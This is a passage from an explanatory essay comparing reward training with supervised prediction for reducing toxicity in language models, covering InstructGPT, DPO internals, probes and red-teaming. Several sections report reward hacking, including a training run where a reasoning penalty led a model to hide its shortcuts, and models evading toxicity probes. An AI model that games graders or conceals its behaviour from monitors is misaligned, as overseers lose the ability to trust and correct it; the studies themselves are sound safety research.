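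On this reading, the predictor determines which texts are possible, and the reward determines which of those are preferred. This explains why a tuned model can stay fluent. Two civil texts with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so the tuned model keeps what the base model learned about which is better English.

The reading also weakens the case for reinforcement learning itself. Korbak and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text, whereas some methods that move a model toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as the standard method. They conclude that reward training succeeds because it matches a good target, not because it maximises reward. Ordinary supervised training also matches a target, the distribution of its training examples. If someone could draw unlimited samples from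 $p^*$, a perfect predictor trained on them would end up as the same model that reward training aims for.

The claim that safer outputs need a reward could mean that something has to supply a preference for them, or that the model has to learn that preference by reinforcement. The Bayesian reading supports only the first.

This account has limits, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It takes the reward as given, although a reward model is only a proxy for what people want and can have exploitable errors. It offers little help in choosing $\beta$. It also describes the end point that training aims for but not how close a real training run gets to it, which matters a great deal.

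### Scoring the whole response

Advocates of reward optimisation think it does something imitation can't, mainly because it scores whole responses, uses bad examples, and trains the model on its own output. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made well-known arguments of this kind in 2023, though mostly about made-up facts rather than toxicity.

The prediction loss weights important and trivial tokens equally. If a demonstration contains the sentence "You are not an idiot", giving "not" too low a probability adds no more to the loss than an equal error in choosing between "big" and "large", although only the first error can turn reassurance into an insult. A reward applies to the finished sentence, so it can fall sharply when the model omits "not" and stay the same when it writes "large" instead of "big".

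A defender of prediction can reply that the token penalties add up to the negative log-probability of the whole text, so a perfect predictor of civil text would write civil text, including every "not". The argument for rewards then applies only to imperfect models, which must make some errors, because the prediction loss doesn't weight errors by how much they matter to people. But all real models are imperfect, so this reply weakens the argument only slightly.

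InstructGPT provides some evidence that a model's outputs can get better without its prediction loss improving. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving.

### Learning from bad examples

Imitation shows a model what to write but never what to avoid. A reward can do both, which is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. For each text the model samples, REINFORCE changes the parameters in the direction

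$$(r(x) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x),$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward of the other samples. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ is the one next-token prediction uses to make a text more likely. Prediction always gives it a weight of 1, while REINFORCE can give it a negative weight and so make the text less likely.

Suppose a model writes four replies to a prompt, three civil (reward 3) and one toxic (reward 0). REINFORCE weights each reply by its reward minus the average reward of the other three, so each civil reply gets a weight of 3 − 2 = 1 and the toxic reply gets 0 − 3 = −3. It therefore pushes the toxic reply down three times as hard as it pushes each civil reply up. SFT on the three civil replies would lower the toxic reply's probability only indirectly, because probabilities add up to one.

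The OLMo experiment by Li and colleagues partly tests this view because DPO uses rejected responses and SFT doesn't. On RealToxicityPrompts, the model trained on 4chan data was about half as toxic after DPO as after SFT, but DPO had no such advantage in the model trained without 4chan data. This fits the researchers' explanation that later training can use a clearer representation of toxicity, although two models are too few to establish it.

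A model can also learn from bad examples without a reward, however. A developer can reverse the sign of the prediction loss on texts labelled toxic. In conditional training, the model learns from toxic text by ordinary prediction, with a tag marking the text as bad. Other methods use rewards during pretraining. All of these methods need somebody to say which examples are bad.

### Training on the model's own output

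When a model generates text, its mistakes become part of the context. If it produces an insult, it then has to continue an insulting text, and a good predictor will do so with more insults. Demonstrations of polite answers rarely show how to recover from such a mistake. Reward training samples whole responses from the model, so these situations appear in training as often as the model produces them.

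SFT and reward training also minimise different divergences. SFT minimises the divergence from the demonstrations to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which mostly penalises the model for giving low probability to text in the demonstrations. Reward training minimises the divergence from the model to the target, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, which mostly penalises the model for producing text that is rare under the target. If the target is 0.03% toxic and the model is still 1% toxic, the divergence is about 0.009 nats in the SFT direction and 0.025 in the reward direction, so reward training penalises the same excess toxicity about three times as much.

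A developer can also generate many responses from the model, keep the ones that score well and fine-tune on those by ordinary next-token prediction. The training data then includes some of the model's own mistakes, such as those in responses that start badly and recover. This method still requires a scorer, but not reinforcement learning.

Training on the model's own output also has a serious drawback when failures are rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. In the worked example, a batch of 256 outputs contains about 26 toxic ones at the start. Once the toxic share falls to 0.03%, 93% of batches contain none, so most updates include no examples of what to avoid.

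They tested this with DistilGPT2, a small base model, and used a toxicity classifier's score for "non-toxic" as the reward. The model continued a single prompt, "This man is a", with at most two tokens. They kept the task this small so they could calculate the exact probability that an output contains a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Two standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly at first, but little after that.

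Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad outputs. That model aims at the distribution

$$\sigma(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\beta r(x)},$$

where $\beta$ now sets how strongly it concentrates on low rewards. This resembles the optimum above with the sign of the reward reversed, so it favours texts that are both bad and fairly likely. RePULSe then lowers the main model's probability of writing them. With the same total number of samples, it ended with a much lower probability of bad outputs than the standard algorithms and almost the same average reward.

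The main version of this test had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective favored keeping toxic text, but the standard algorithms still stalled. The floor in the formula is therefore only one reason toxicity remains after reward training, and having too few bad samples may matter more in practice. The test used one prompt and two tokens, which is much simpler than a chatbot, but the cause of the stall is general.

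### InstructGPT

InstructGPT was the first widely known test of this approach on a large model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages:

1. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. It collected contractors' rankings of between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict them. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss was $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability.
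3. It trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, using an algorithm called PPO, with a KL penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. The final version also mixed in some next-token prediction on pretraining text.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The toxicity results were much less impressive. OpenAI drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic, and scored the models' continuations with Perspective. The table gives the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

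| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3, and the model trained only on demonstrations was slightly less toxic than both. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT improved to about the level of the demonstration model. When told to be biased, it was far more toxic than the other two models.

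Human raters broadly agreed about the first two conditions. They rated the demonstration model the least toxic of the three but also liked its continuations least. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests this model may have written very short or degenerate text, which would make its low toxicity less impressive.

The reward evidently taught the model to follow instructions to be either respectful or biased, so a reward for helpfulness can make a model more toxic if someone asks it to be. The gap between the respectful and biased conditions is 0.05 for GPT-3, 0.06 for the demonstration model and 0.20 for InstructGPT. This fits OpenAI's guidance to contractors, which was to put helpfulness first during training even when a user requested something potentially harmful.

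OpenAI found that a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. At $\beta = 0.02$, the formula implies that even a small reward gap of 0.2 between civil and toxic text would, at the optimum, divide the odds of toxic text by about 22,000. These results show no reduction close to that size. The reward model probably barely penalised toxicity on these prompts, which didn't resemble the customer requests in its training data, and the training probably also stopped well short of the optimum.

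### Red-teaming at three sizes

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022) reports on 38,961 red-teaming attacks, in which people deliberately tried to make models produce harmful output. It compares four types of model at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters: a plain language model; one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one with rejection sampling; and one trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless.

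The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. This is better evidence for rewards than the InstructGPT results, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic explicitly trained for harmlessness. It also suggests that a bigger predictor isn't safer by default, which the matching argument also implies.

A flat trend in the comparison doesn't mean that a method failed, since the method could work equally well at every model size. Rejection sampling also uses a scorer, so it doesn't represent prediction alone. More importantly, the comparison didn't include a model trained only on demonstrations of harmless behaviour. It shows that RLHF gained more from scale than prompting did, but not that imitating good examples would have fallen short.

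The successful attacks ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical content, so the result covers other harmful content as well as toxicity. Comparisons between training stages in current chat models address the question about demonstrations more directly.

### Recent experiments with a toxicity reward

InstructGPT's reward covered everything people like in a response. Two experiments from 2026 use a reward only for non-toxic text, which makes them a cleaner test of whether a reward reduces toxicity. Both train GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small base model from 2021, to continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts, using PPO with a KL penalty and a reward from the same hate-speech classifier. They score the final outputs with a different classifier to check that the model hasn't merely learned to exploit the first.

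In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on about 28,000 openings and tested on 500 others, all fairly toxic. They compared standard PPO with versions that discard a sampled response if they estimate that learning from it would not raise the expected reward on separate prompts. The simplest version filters once per round of sampling. The others filter at every small update, either for the model as a whole or separately for each layer.

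The scores below are average toxicity probabilities over five runs.

| Method | Reward classifier | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.20% | 6.98% |
| Filter once per round | 0.01% | 1.71% |
| Filter at each update, whole model | 0.01% | 0.84% |
| Filter at each update, layer by layer | 0.02% | 0.68% |

Standard PPO's toxicity score is 35 times as high on the separate classifier as on the one that supplied the reward. Some of this gap may come from PPO exploiting flaws in the reward classifier, but the separate classifier is also an odd choice, since it comes from a toolkit for Danish and the outputs are in English. Hu and colleagues also used two English classifiers trained on Jigsaw comments. One of them gave standard PPO a score of 0.85%, much closer to the reward classifier's. Filtering at each update still reduced toxicity about tenfold on every classifier, so the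 main result doesn't depend on the Danish one.

The effect of filtering depended on what the researchers filtered for. When they kept responses that improved PPO's own training loss instead of those that improved the expected reward, the final models were about as toxic as those trained with standard PPO.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also discarded unhelpful responses, but they estimated each response's effect over several rounds of training instead of one. They used a KL coefficient of 0.4 and tested on 200 toxic Wikipedia comments, which are much longer than the training prompts and come from a different source. Their method reached standard PPO's lowest toxicity more than three times as fast, even though each step took about 1.5 times as long. They also relied on the Danish classifier, but without an English one to check it.

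They also measured fluency, because a model can avoid toxicity by writing nonsense. At equal toxicity, the median perplexity of the continuations, measured by GPT-2 Large, was 43 for their faster method and 51 for standard training. The error margins are wide, so this is weak evidence that the faster method improved fluency, but there is no sign that it made the text worse.

In both experiments, the researchers kept the model, the reward and the basic algorithm the same but changed which samples the model learned from. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, this changed the final toxicity tenfold. How much a reward reduces toxicity therefore depends on the choice of samples, even for one model and one classifier. Neither experiment compares reward training with SFT on responses that the same classifier rated as civil. That comparison would isolate what reinforcement learning adds, and it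 would need little compute on a model of this size.

### Does the reward only amplify what prediction learned?

A reward model usually starts as a predictor. To build InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 already trained on demonstrations, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number. The hate-speech classifier in the 2026 experiments started as RoBERTa, which learned by predicting missing words. Someone who thinks prediction is enough can therefore object that reward training only transfers what one predictor has already learned about toxicity to another.

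Most of the knowledge does seem to come from prediction. A ranking of nine responses carries at most $\log_2(9!)$, or about 18.5 bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts carried at most about 76 kilobytes. Like the labels for a probe, that is far too little to teach a model what an insult is. The final stage of training also used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that score activations can generalise to paraphrases, evidently because the predictor already represents similar meanings similarly.

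The formula for the optimum also supports the objection. The reward multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it can't produce a text that the base model gives zero probability. In principle, with a reward gap of 3 and $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is about 3.3 million, enough to make a one-in-a-million reply the usual one. In practice, training can only reward replies that the model produces, and a run with 28,000 samples, like the one by Hu and colleagues, has only about a 3% chance of including a one-in-a-million reply. Reward training therefore mostly strengthens behaviour that the model already shows fairly often, which is a good reason to begin with demonstrations, as OpenAI did.

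But the word "only" in the objection understates what the reward contributes. A base model's knowledge of insults helps it write them in a flame war as much as it could help it avoid them. The 76 kilobytes of rankings need to show that people would rather not be insulted, without having to define an insult. Prediction loss on unselected text doesn't train a model to act on that preference.

The contractors' judgments also limit the reward. On average, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. A reward model can therefore substitute for a typical contractor reasonably well, but optimising against it also reinforces any mistaken or idiosyncratic preferences the contractors share.

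## The view that reward training hides toxicity without removing it

Reward training can make a model write far less abuse, but critics argue that the model keeps the ability to write it. If they are right, the abuse can return when someone alters the model slightly or finds a prompt that the training didn't cover. Their evidence comes from measurements inside tuned models and from cases where a model's score improved but the trait it was meant to measure remained.

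### What DPO changes inside GPT-2

The best-known measurements come from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), who studied the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They first trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations, using Jigsaw's labelled comments. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and they used its weights as a direction for toxicity. They then searched the model for parts that push the activations in that direction.

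Each layer of GPT-2 contains 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a *key vector* $k_i$, which determines when the neuron is active, and a *value vector* $v_i$, which determines what it adds to the activations $x$. Together, the neurons in one layer add

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x),$$

where the function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or nearly zero. If $v_i$ points toward the vector $e_w$ that stands for a word $w$, the neuron makes that word more likely. It multiplies the word's probability by $e^{m_i (e_w \cdot v_i)}$, before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

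Suppose $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 0.5 for some insult. The neuron makes the insult about 7.4 times as likely when its activation $m_i$ is 4, but only about 1.6 times as likely when $m_i$ is 1. So a model can write fewer insults without any change to $v_i$ if something earlier in the model keeps $m_i$ low.

Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Some promote swear words, and others promote contemptuous words such as "arrogant" and "coward". To test whether these vectors affect the model's output, they subtracted one of them from the last layer's activations as the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

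DPO training used 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, each pair with one ordinary continuation and one steered toward toxicity. It lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 21.7 to 23.3. The original model continued "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity, while the tuned model continued it with "work" and a compliment.

DPO barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original (1 means the same direction). But the toxic value vectors' activations had dropped, because tiny changes throughout the earlier layers had together shifted $x$ away from the key vectors that trigger the toxic neurons.

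Most of the shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive. An inactive GPT-2 neuron usually has a slightly negative activation, so moving its value vector one way pushes $x$ the other way. If the activation is −0.1 and the value vector moves by −0.001 along some direction, the neuron adds a negligible 0.0001 in that direction, but 20,000 such neurons add 2. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the starting model encourages this kind of solution because each weight barely changes.

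Finally, they tried to undo the training by taking the seven neurons closest to the toxicity direction and multiplying their key vectors by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, and perplexity didn't get worse. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

The unchanged value vectors are good evidence for this conclusion, but the reversal is weaker evidence. Multiplying a key vector by ten does more than restore a neuron's old activity. If $k_i \cdot x$ is 0.5, the multiplication raises the activation from about 0.35 to about 5, or 14 times as high. The test shows that amplifying seven neurons can make the model produce a lot of toxic text. A more informative test would return the neurons to their original activity, or amplify the same neurons in the original GPT-2 for comparison.

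### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran roughly the reverse of the first of these tests. In each of four pretrained models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify on the same 1,199 openings.

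| Model | Before | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Small shifts in 55% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.125 |

The toxic neurons account for about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and only 2% to 3% in the other two models. The rest comes from small changes in activity across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons push less toward toxicity and the others push more, so the improvement is the net effect of changes that largely cancel each other out.

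The last column shows a method that Yang and colleagues built from this finding. It leaves the weights unchanged and moves the activations of about 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in whichever direction reduces toxicity. This matched or beat DPO on all four models, although the text then overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia continuations.

These results correct the explanation by Lee and colleagues but support their main conclusion, since the value vectors barely changed in the newer models either. They also suggest that the reversal was complete because it pushed seven toxic neurons far beyond normal. If the toxic neurons account for only a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2, returning seven of them to normal should restore at most a quarter of the toxicity.

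Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring them back, but they didn't test this. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could instead be harder to undo by disturbing a few of them, because the change in the others would remain.

### Other algorithms and other objectives

The critics' claim covers reward training in general, but both of these studies used only DPO. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods on three small models already trained as assistants. They used general preference data rather than toxicity data. After training with each method, they fitted probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

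KTO and GRPO made the difference easier to read from the activations. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, left it about the same. DPO and ORPO both made it harder to read in two of the three models, although ORPO also damaged those two models' general performance. So a finding about how DPO changes a model's internals may not hold for PPO, or even for DPO in another model.

A different objective may be able to remove what DPO leaves behind. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, start from the same kind of data as DPO, with a toxic and a civil continuation for each prompt. But they train on the activations as well as the output. A small extra network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the activations at each token whether the continuation is the toxic or the civil one. The language model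 learns to make that impossible by minimising

$$\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha) L_{\text{dom}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on civil text have moved from the original model's, $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the discriminator's error, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the language model's loss falls as the discriminator's error rises. The discriminator reads the last layer before the output, and the output depends only on that layer. If a toxic continuation produces the same activations there as a civil one, the model predicts the same next words after both, so it can't keep producing toxic text.

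On GPT-2 Small, this method (REPO) lowered the toxicity score to 0.096 on prompts like those in its training data, compared with 0.151 for DPO. The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back by fine-tuning on ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, by cancelling the average shift in activations caused by training, and by searching for prompts that recreate the original model's activations. They report that REPO resisted relearning and prompt attacks that defeated earlier methods.

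The largest model tested has 2 billion parameters, so this is early evidence. Still, REPO learns from the same pairs as DPO, which suggests that DPO hides toxicity because it scores only the output, not because it uses preferences. REPO may also have a drawback that toxicity scores don't measure, since a model whose last layer can't distinguish toxic from civil text may be worse at telling a moderator whether a comment is abusive.

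### How a score can improve while the trait remains

Two models that write the same text get the same score in reward training, even if one could easily write abuse and the other couldn't. The usual reward objective doesn't require a model to lose that ability either, since at its optimum, equally rewarded insults keep the same probabilities relative to each other as before training.

The classifier used to score outputs can also miss some of the toxicity. Suppose 8% of a model's outputs are openly abusive, 2% are abusive in a way that the classifier misses, and 90% are civil. Training divides the odds of open abuse against civil text by 20 and doesn't change the odds of hidden abuse against civil text. Open abuse then falls to 0.4% of outputs, while hidden abuse rises slightly to 2.2%, because some of the probability lost from open abuse shifts to it. The classifier measures a 95% drop in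 abuse, but total abuse has fallen from 10% to 2.6%, and five-sixths of what is left is the kind the classifier can't detect.

In this example, the training still does a lot of good, and it does harm only if something also rewards the hidden abuse. For *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned LLaMA-13B by reinforcement learning with a reward that ranked implicit toxicity, such as sarcasm or an insinuation about a group, above both open abuse and harmless text. They then tested five classifiers on the toxic responses. A classifier trained on people's attempts to provoke chatbots missed 90%, and an OpenAI model prompted to act as a classifier missed 63%.

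This shows that a reward can teach a model to write toxic text that classifiers miss, but nobody would use that reward to make a chatbot safer. An ordinary toxicity reward would have this effect only if disguised abuse earned a high score for another reason, such as raters enjoying the sarcasm. Wen and colleagues also found that classifiers improved considerably after training on the new examples, so a developer can catch at least some of the missed text by updating the scorer.

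In their 2024 paper *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found an unplanned gap between how language models judged African American English and how they described Black people. The researchers gave models short texts in African American English or Standard American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked what the writer was like. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". When asked about Black people directly, the models trained with human feedback gave much more favourable descriptions.

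GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, showed less overt prejudice than its predecessor GPT-3, which was not, but its covert prejudice was no weaker. This covert prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was one sentence the defendant had said, the models convicted 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of Standard American English.

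GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in more than its feedback training, so this comparison can't show whether that training caused the result. Prejudice about a speaker also differs from toxic language, since a model can recommend a conviction in polite words. But the result is what one would expect if raters objected to racist statements and rarely saw, or didn't notice, the same prejudice when dialect triggered it. Raters who are biased about dialect, as some toxicity annotators are, would be even less likely to correct it.

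Overt prejudice doesn't always disappear first. In 2025, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that models associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and that the bias was stronger when the prompt labelled someone a dialect speaker than when it only showed the dialect. This may be because developers and raters have paid far more attention to statements about race than to statements about people from regions such as Bavaria.

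### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a case, involving shortcuts rather than toxicity, in which a penalty made a model less open about taking them without making them rarer. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a good grade without doing the task, such as writing code that recognises the grader's tests and returns the expected answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions a shortcut the model is about to take.

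Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that during one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

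If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour had become more common and harder to spot.

Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results next to a benchmark on which Gemini models control the content of their written reasoning better than OpenAI's do. A model with more of this control can presumably learn to leave things out more easily.

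The parallel with toxicity is only partial. A shortcut is harmful whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning, so hiding the mention doesn't help. Insults do most of their harm when people read them, so a model that stops writing them has fixed most of the problem, whatever remains in its activations. The Google case is closer to the dialect results, where the visible signs of prejudice faded but the decisions stayed biased.

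### Training against a toxicity probe

If training on scores of a model's text leaves its internals unchanged, a developer could instead score the internals with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations. The model might then learn to produce activations that the probe misclassifies. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested this on the base version of Gemma 3 1B, with toxic comments from Civil Comments as prompts.

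In the DPO experiments, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. Either a text classifier or one or more probes picked the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. In the SFT experiments, the model trained on the toxic comments by next-token prediction, with or without a penalty equal to the probe's toxicity probability. This setup imitates a developer who wants the information in unfiltered text without the abuse.

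After training, the researchers checked two kinds of probe on the tuned model's activations. One kind was fitted before training but not used in it, and the other was fitted to the tuned model. About 22% to 23% of the base model's responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, old probes kept out of training | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
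| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After DPO with probes, even the probes used to choose the training responses still scored 0.977 or higher. Training with the text classifier, which never had access to the activations, harmed the probes' performance more than training with the probes did. The paper suggests that choosing responses by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe reads.

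There was slight evidence of evasion in SFT, where the penalty could act directly on the activations. The single probe used as the penalty scored 0.942 after training, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A newly fitted probe scored 0.973, so the information was still there in a slightly different direction.

Each experiment was run only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is only four responses. A more basic problem is that the probe results are ambiguous. A probe that still works helps someone monitor the model, but we would also expect it to work if the toxicity were only hidden. If the probe stops working, that could mean the toxicity has gone or that it has moved somewhere the probe can't find. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether training on probes removed the toxic processing or only kept it out of the responses.

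### Does a tuned model have a stake in its output?

Some people think reward training loses something more general than the ability to find toxicity with a probe. They debated this with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, in an online discussion about whether RLHF research had been good for safety.

The critics note that a base model's probabilities estimate what comes next. If the model skews these estimates to bring about some result, its predictions get worse and training corrects it. A base model can still write the words of a deceitful or abusive character, but on this view the deceit belongs to the character, just as a villain's deceit doesn't belong to the novelist. A tuned model's probabilities reflect how well each continuation fits whatever the reward favoured, so they no longer estimate anything. That departure from honest prediction could in principle include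 goals of the model's own. If it did, the model's intermediate layers might also change in ways that mislead anyone who inspects them.

One commenter illustrated this with two models that produce identical output, one trained with a reward from probes that detect truthfulness and the other trained only to predict the first model's output. The commenter expected the first model to score as more truthful on the probes, because training had optimised it for that.

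This critic also thought that getting prediction right was much more likely than getting values right, because a base model learns from a vast quantity of text, while reward training uses a small number of judgments from people with biases of their own.

Christiano was unconvinced, because both kinds of model produce text that affects the world, and in both cases we know what the training optimised but not what the model is doing internally. He asked what "fighting" its developers would mean for a tuned model, and what a developer could do about a dangerous character in a base model that wouldn't also work on a tuned one. He also couldn't see which important safety property a model would lose by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text. His main critic agreed with him about demonstrators and limited the worry to training that doesn't amount to accurately predicting anyone.

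That concession narrows the disagreement a good deal, since it exempts SFT on human demonstrations from the objection. The Bayesian reading of reward training may narrow it further, because at the optimum the tuned model's probabilities would still be estimates of what someone would write, given the evidence in the reward. Real training runs may not reach that optimum, though.

The probe experiments are a small test of the commenter's prediction. The researchers believe that the SFT penalty lowered all the probe's scores but left toxic and civil responses in roughly the same order. The commenter expected this result, in which the scores fell more than the toxicity they were meant to measure. But refitting the probe restored most of its performance, so in this case the penalty didn't prevent inspection.

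For toxicity, Christiano seems to have the stronger argument. Someone who is insulted is no better off if the model was only predicting what a hostile stranger would write. The critics' distinction matters more for deception, where a developer may have to rely on a model's internals because its answers can't be trusted.

### Is hiding toxicity enough?

Defenders of reward training can accept most of the measurements and deny that they matter much in practice. Someone chatting with a model on a company's website can't multiply its key vectors by ten or fine-tune its weights. That person cares how often the model writes abuse, and DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score on prompts that researchers had picked as the worst.

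This defence works well for hosted models given ordinary prompts. It is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because ten toxic examples and a little computing time may be enough to undo the training. It can also fail when users have no access to the weights, as it did when InstructGPT was prompted to be biased.

Removing toxicity completely has drawbacks too. A moderator's assistant has to recognise abuse, a translator may have to reproduce it, and a novelist may want a character who swears. For these uses, a model that can write toxic text but rarely does is better than one that can't.

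The defenders' other reply is that imitation has the same weakness. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial tasks by ordinary supervised training, and those models also kept their old abilities. They learned a thin "wrapper", mostly in the late layers, that changed the output, and a little further training on a related task quickly brought the old ability back. Lee and colleagues contrast these results with their own, where the changes were more spread out, and suspect that the changes from supervised training are more concentrated because it usually has no KL penalty.

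A polite prompt removes even less toxicity, since it doesn't change the weights. Any light adjustment to a pretrained model therefore seems to leave toxicity in place, so the critics' case against reward training in particular depends on whether reward-trained models become toxic again more easily than models trained by imitation. Someone could test this by tuning copies of one base model with SFT, DPO and PPO until they were equally non-toxic, then fine-tuning each copy on the same ten toxic examples and comparing how quickly the toxicity returned. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran this kind of test on DPO and several other methods, but not on SFT.

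## The view that prediction is enough if the text is labelled or selected

A good predictor writes abuse about as often as its training text contains it, so one solution is to keep the prediction loss and change the text. A developer can delete abusive passages, rewrite them, or tag them so that the model learns to distinguish them from civil text. If 2% of replies in the training text are abusive and the developer deletes them all, the best predictor never writes abuse. If the developer instead tags every reply as abusive or civil, the best predictor learns how abusive people write but writes no abuse after a civil tag.

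### Five ways to use a toxicity score

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues compared several versions of this idea with plain prediction. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other text. They used Detoxify to estimate the probability that each sentence $s$ was toxic. The reward $R(s)$ was minus that probability, so it ranged from −1 for the most toxic sentences to 0 for the least toxic.

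Let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability that the model gives to sentence $s_i$ after everything before it. Plain prediction maximises $\sum_i \ell_i$. The alternatives were:

- Filtering maximises the same sum, but only over documents whose average reward is above a threshold $t$. The researchers kept roughly the best quarter of the documents and trained on them four times.
- Conditional training puts a tag $c_i$ before each sentence, "good" if $R(s_i) \ge t$ and "bad" otherwise, and maximises the log-probability of the tags and sentences together. To generate text, the researchers supply the good tag and prevent the model from writing either tag itself.
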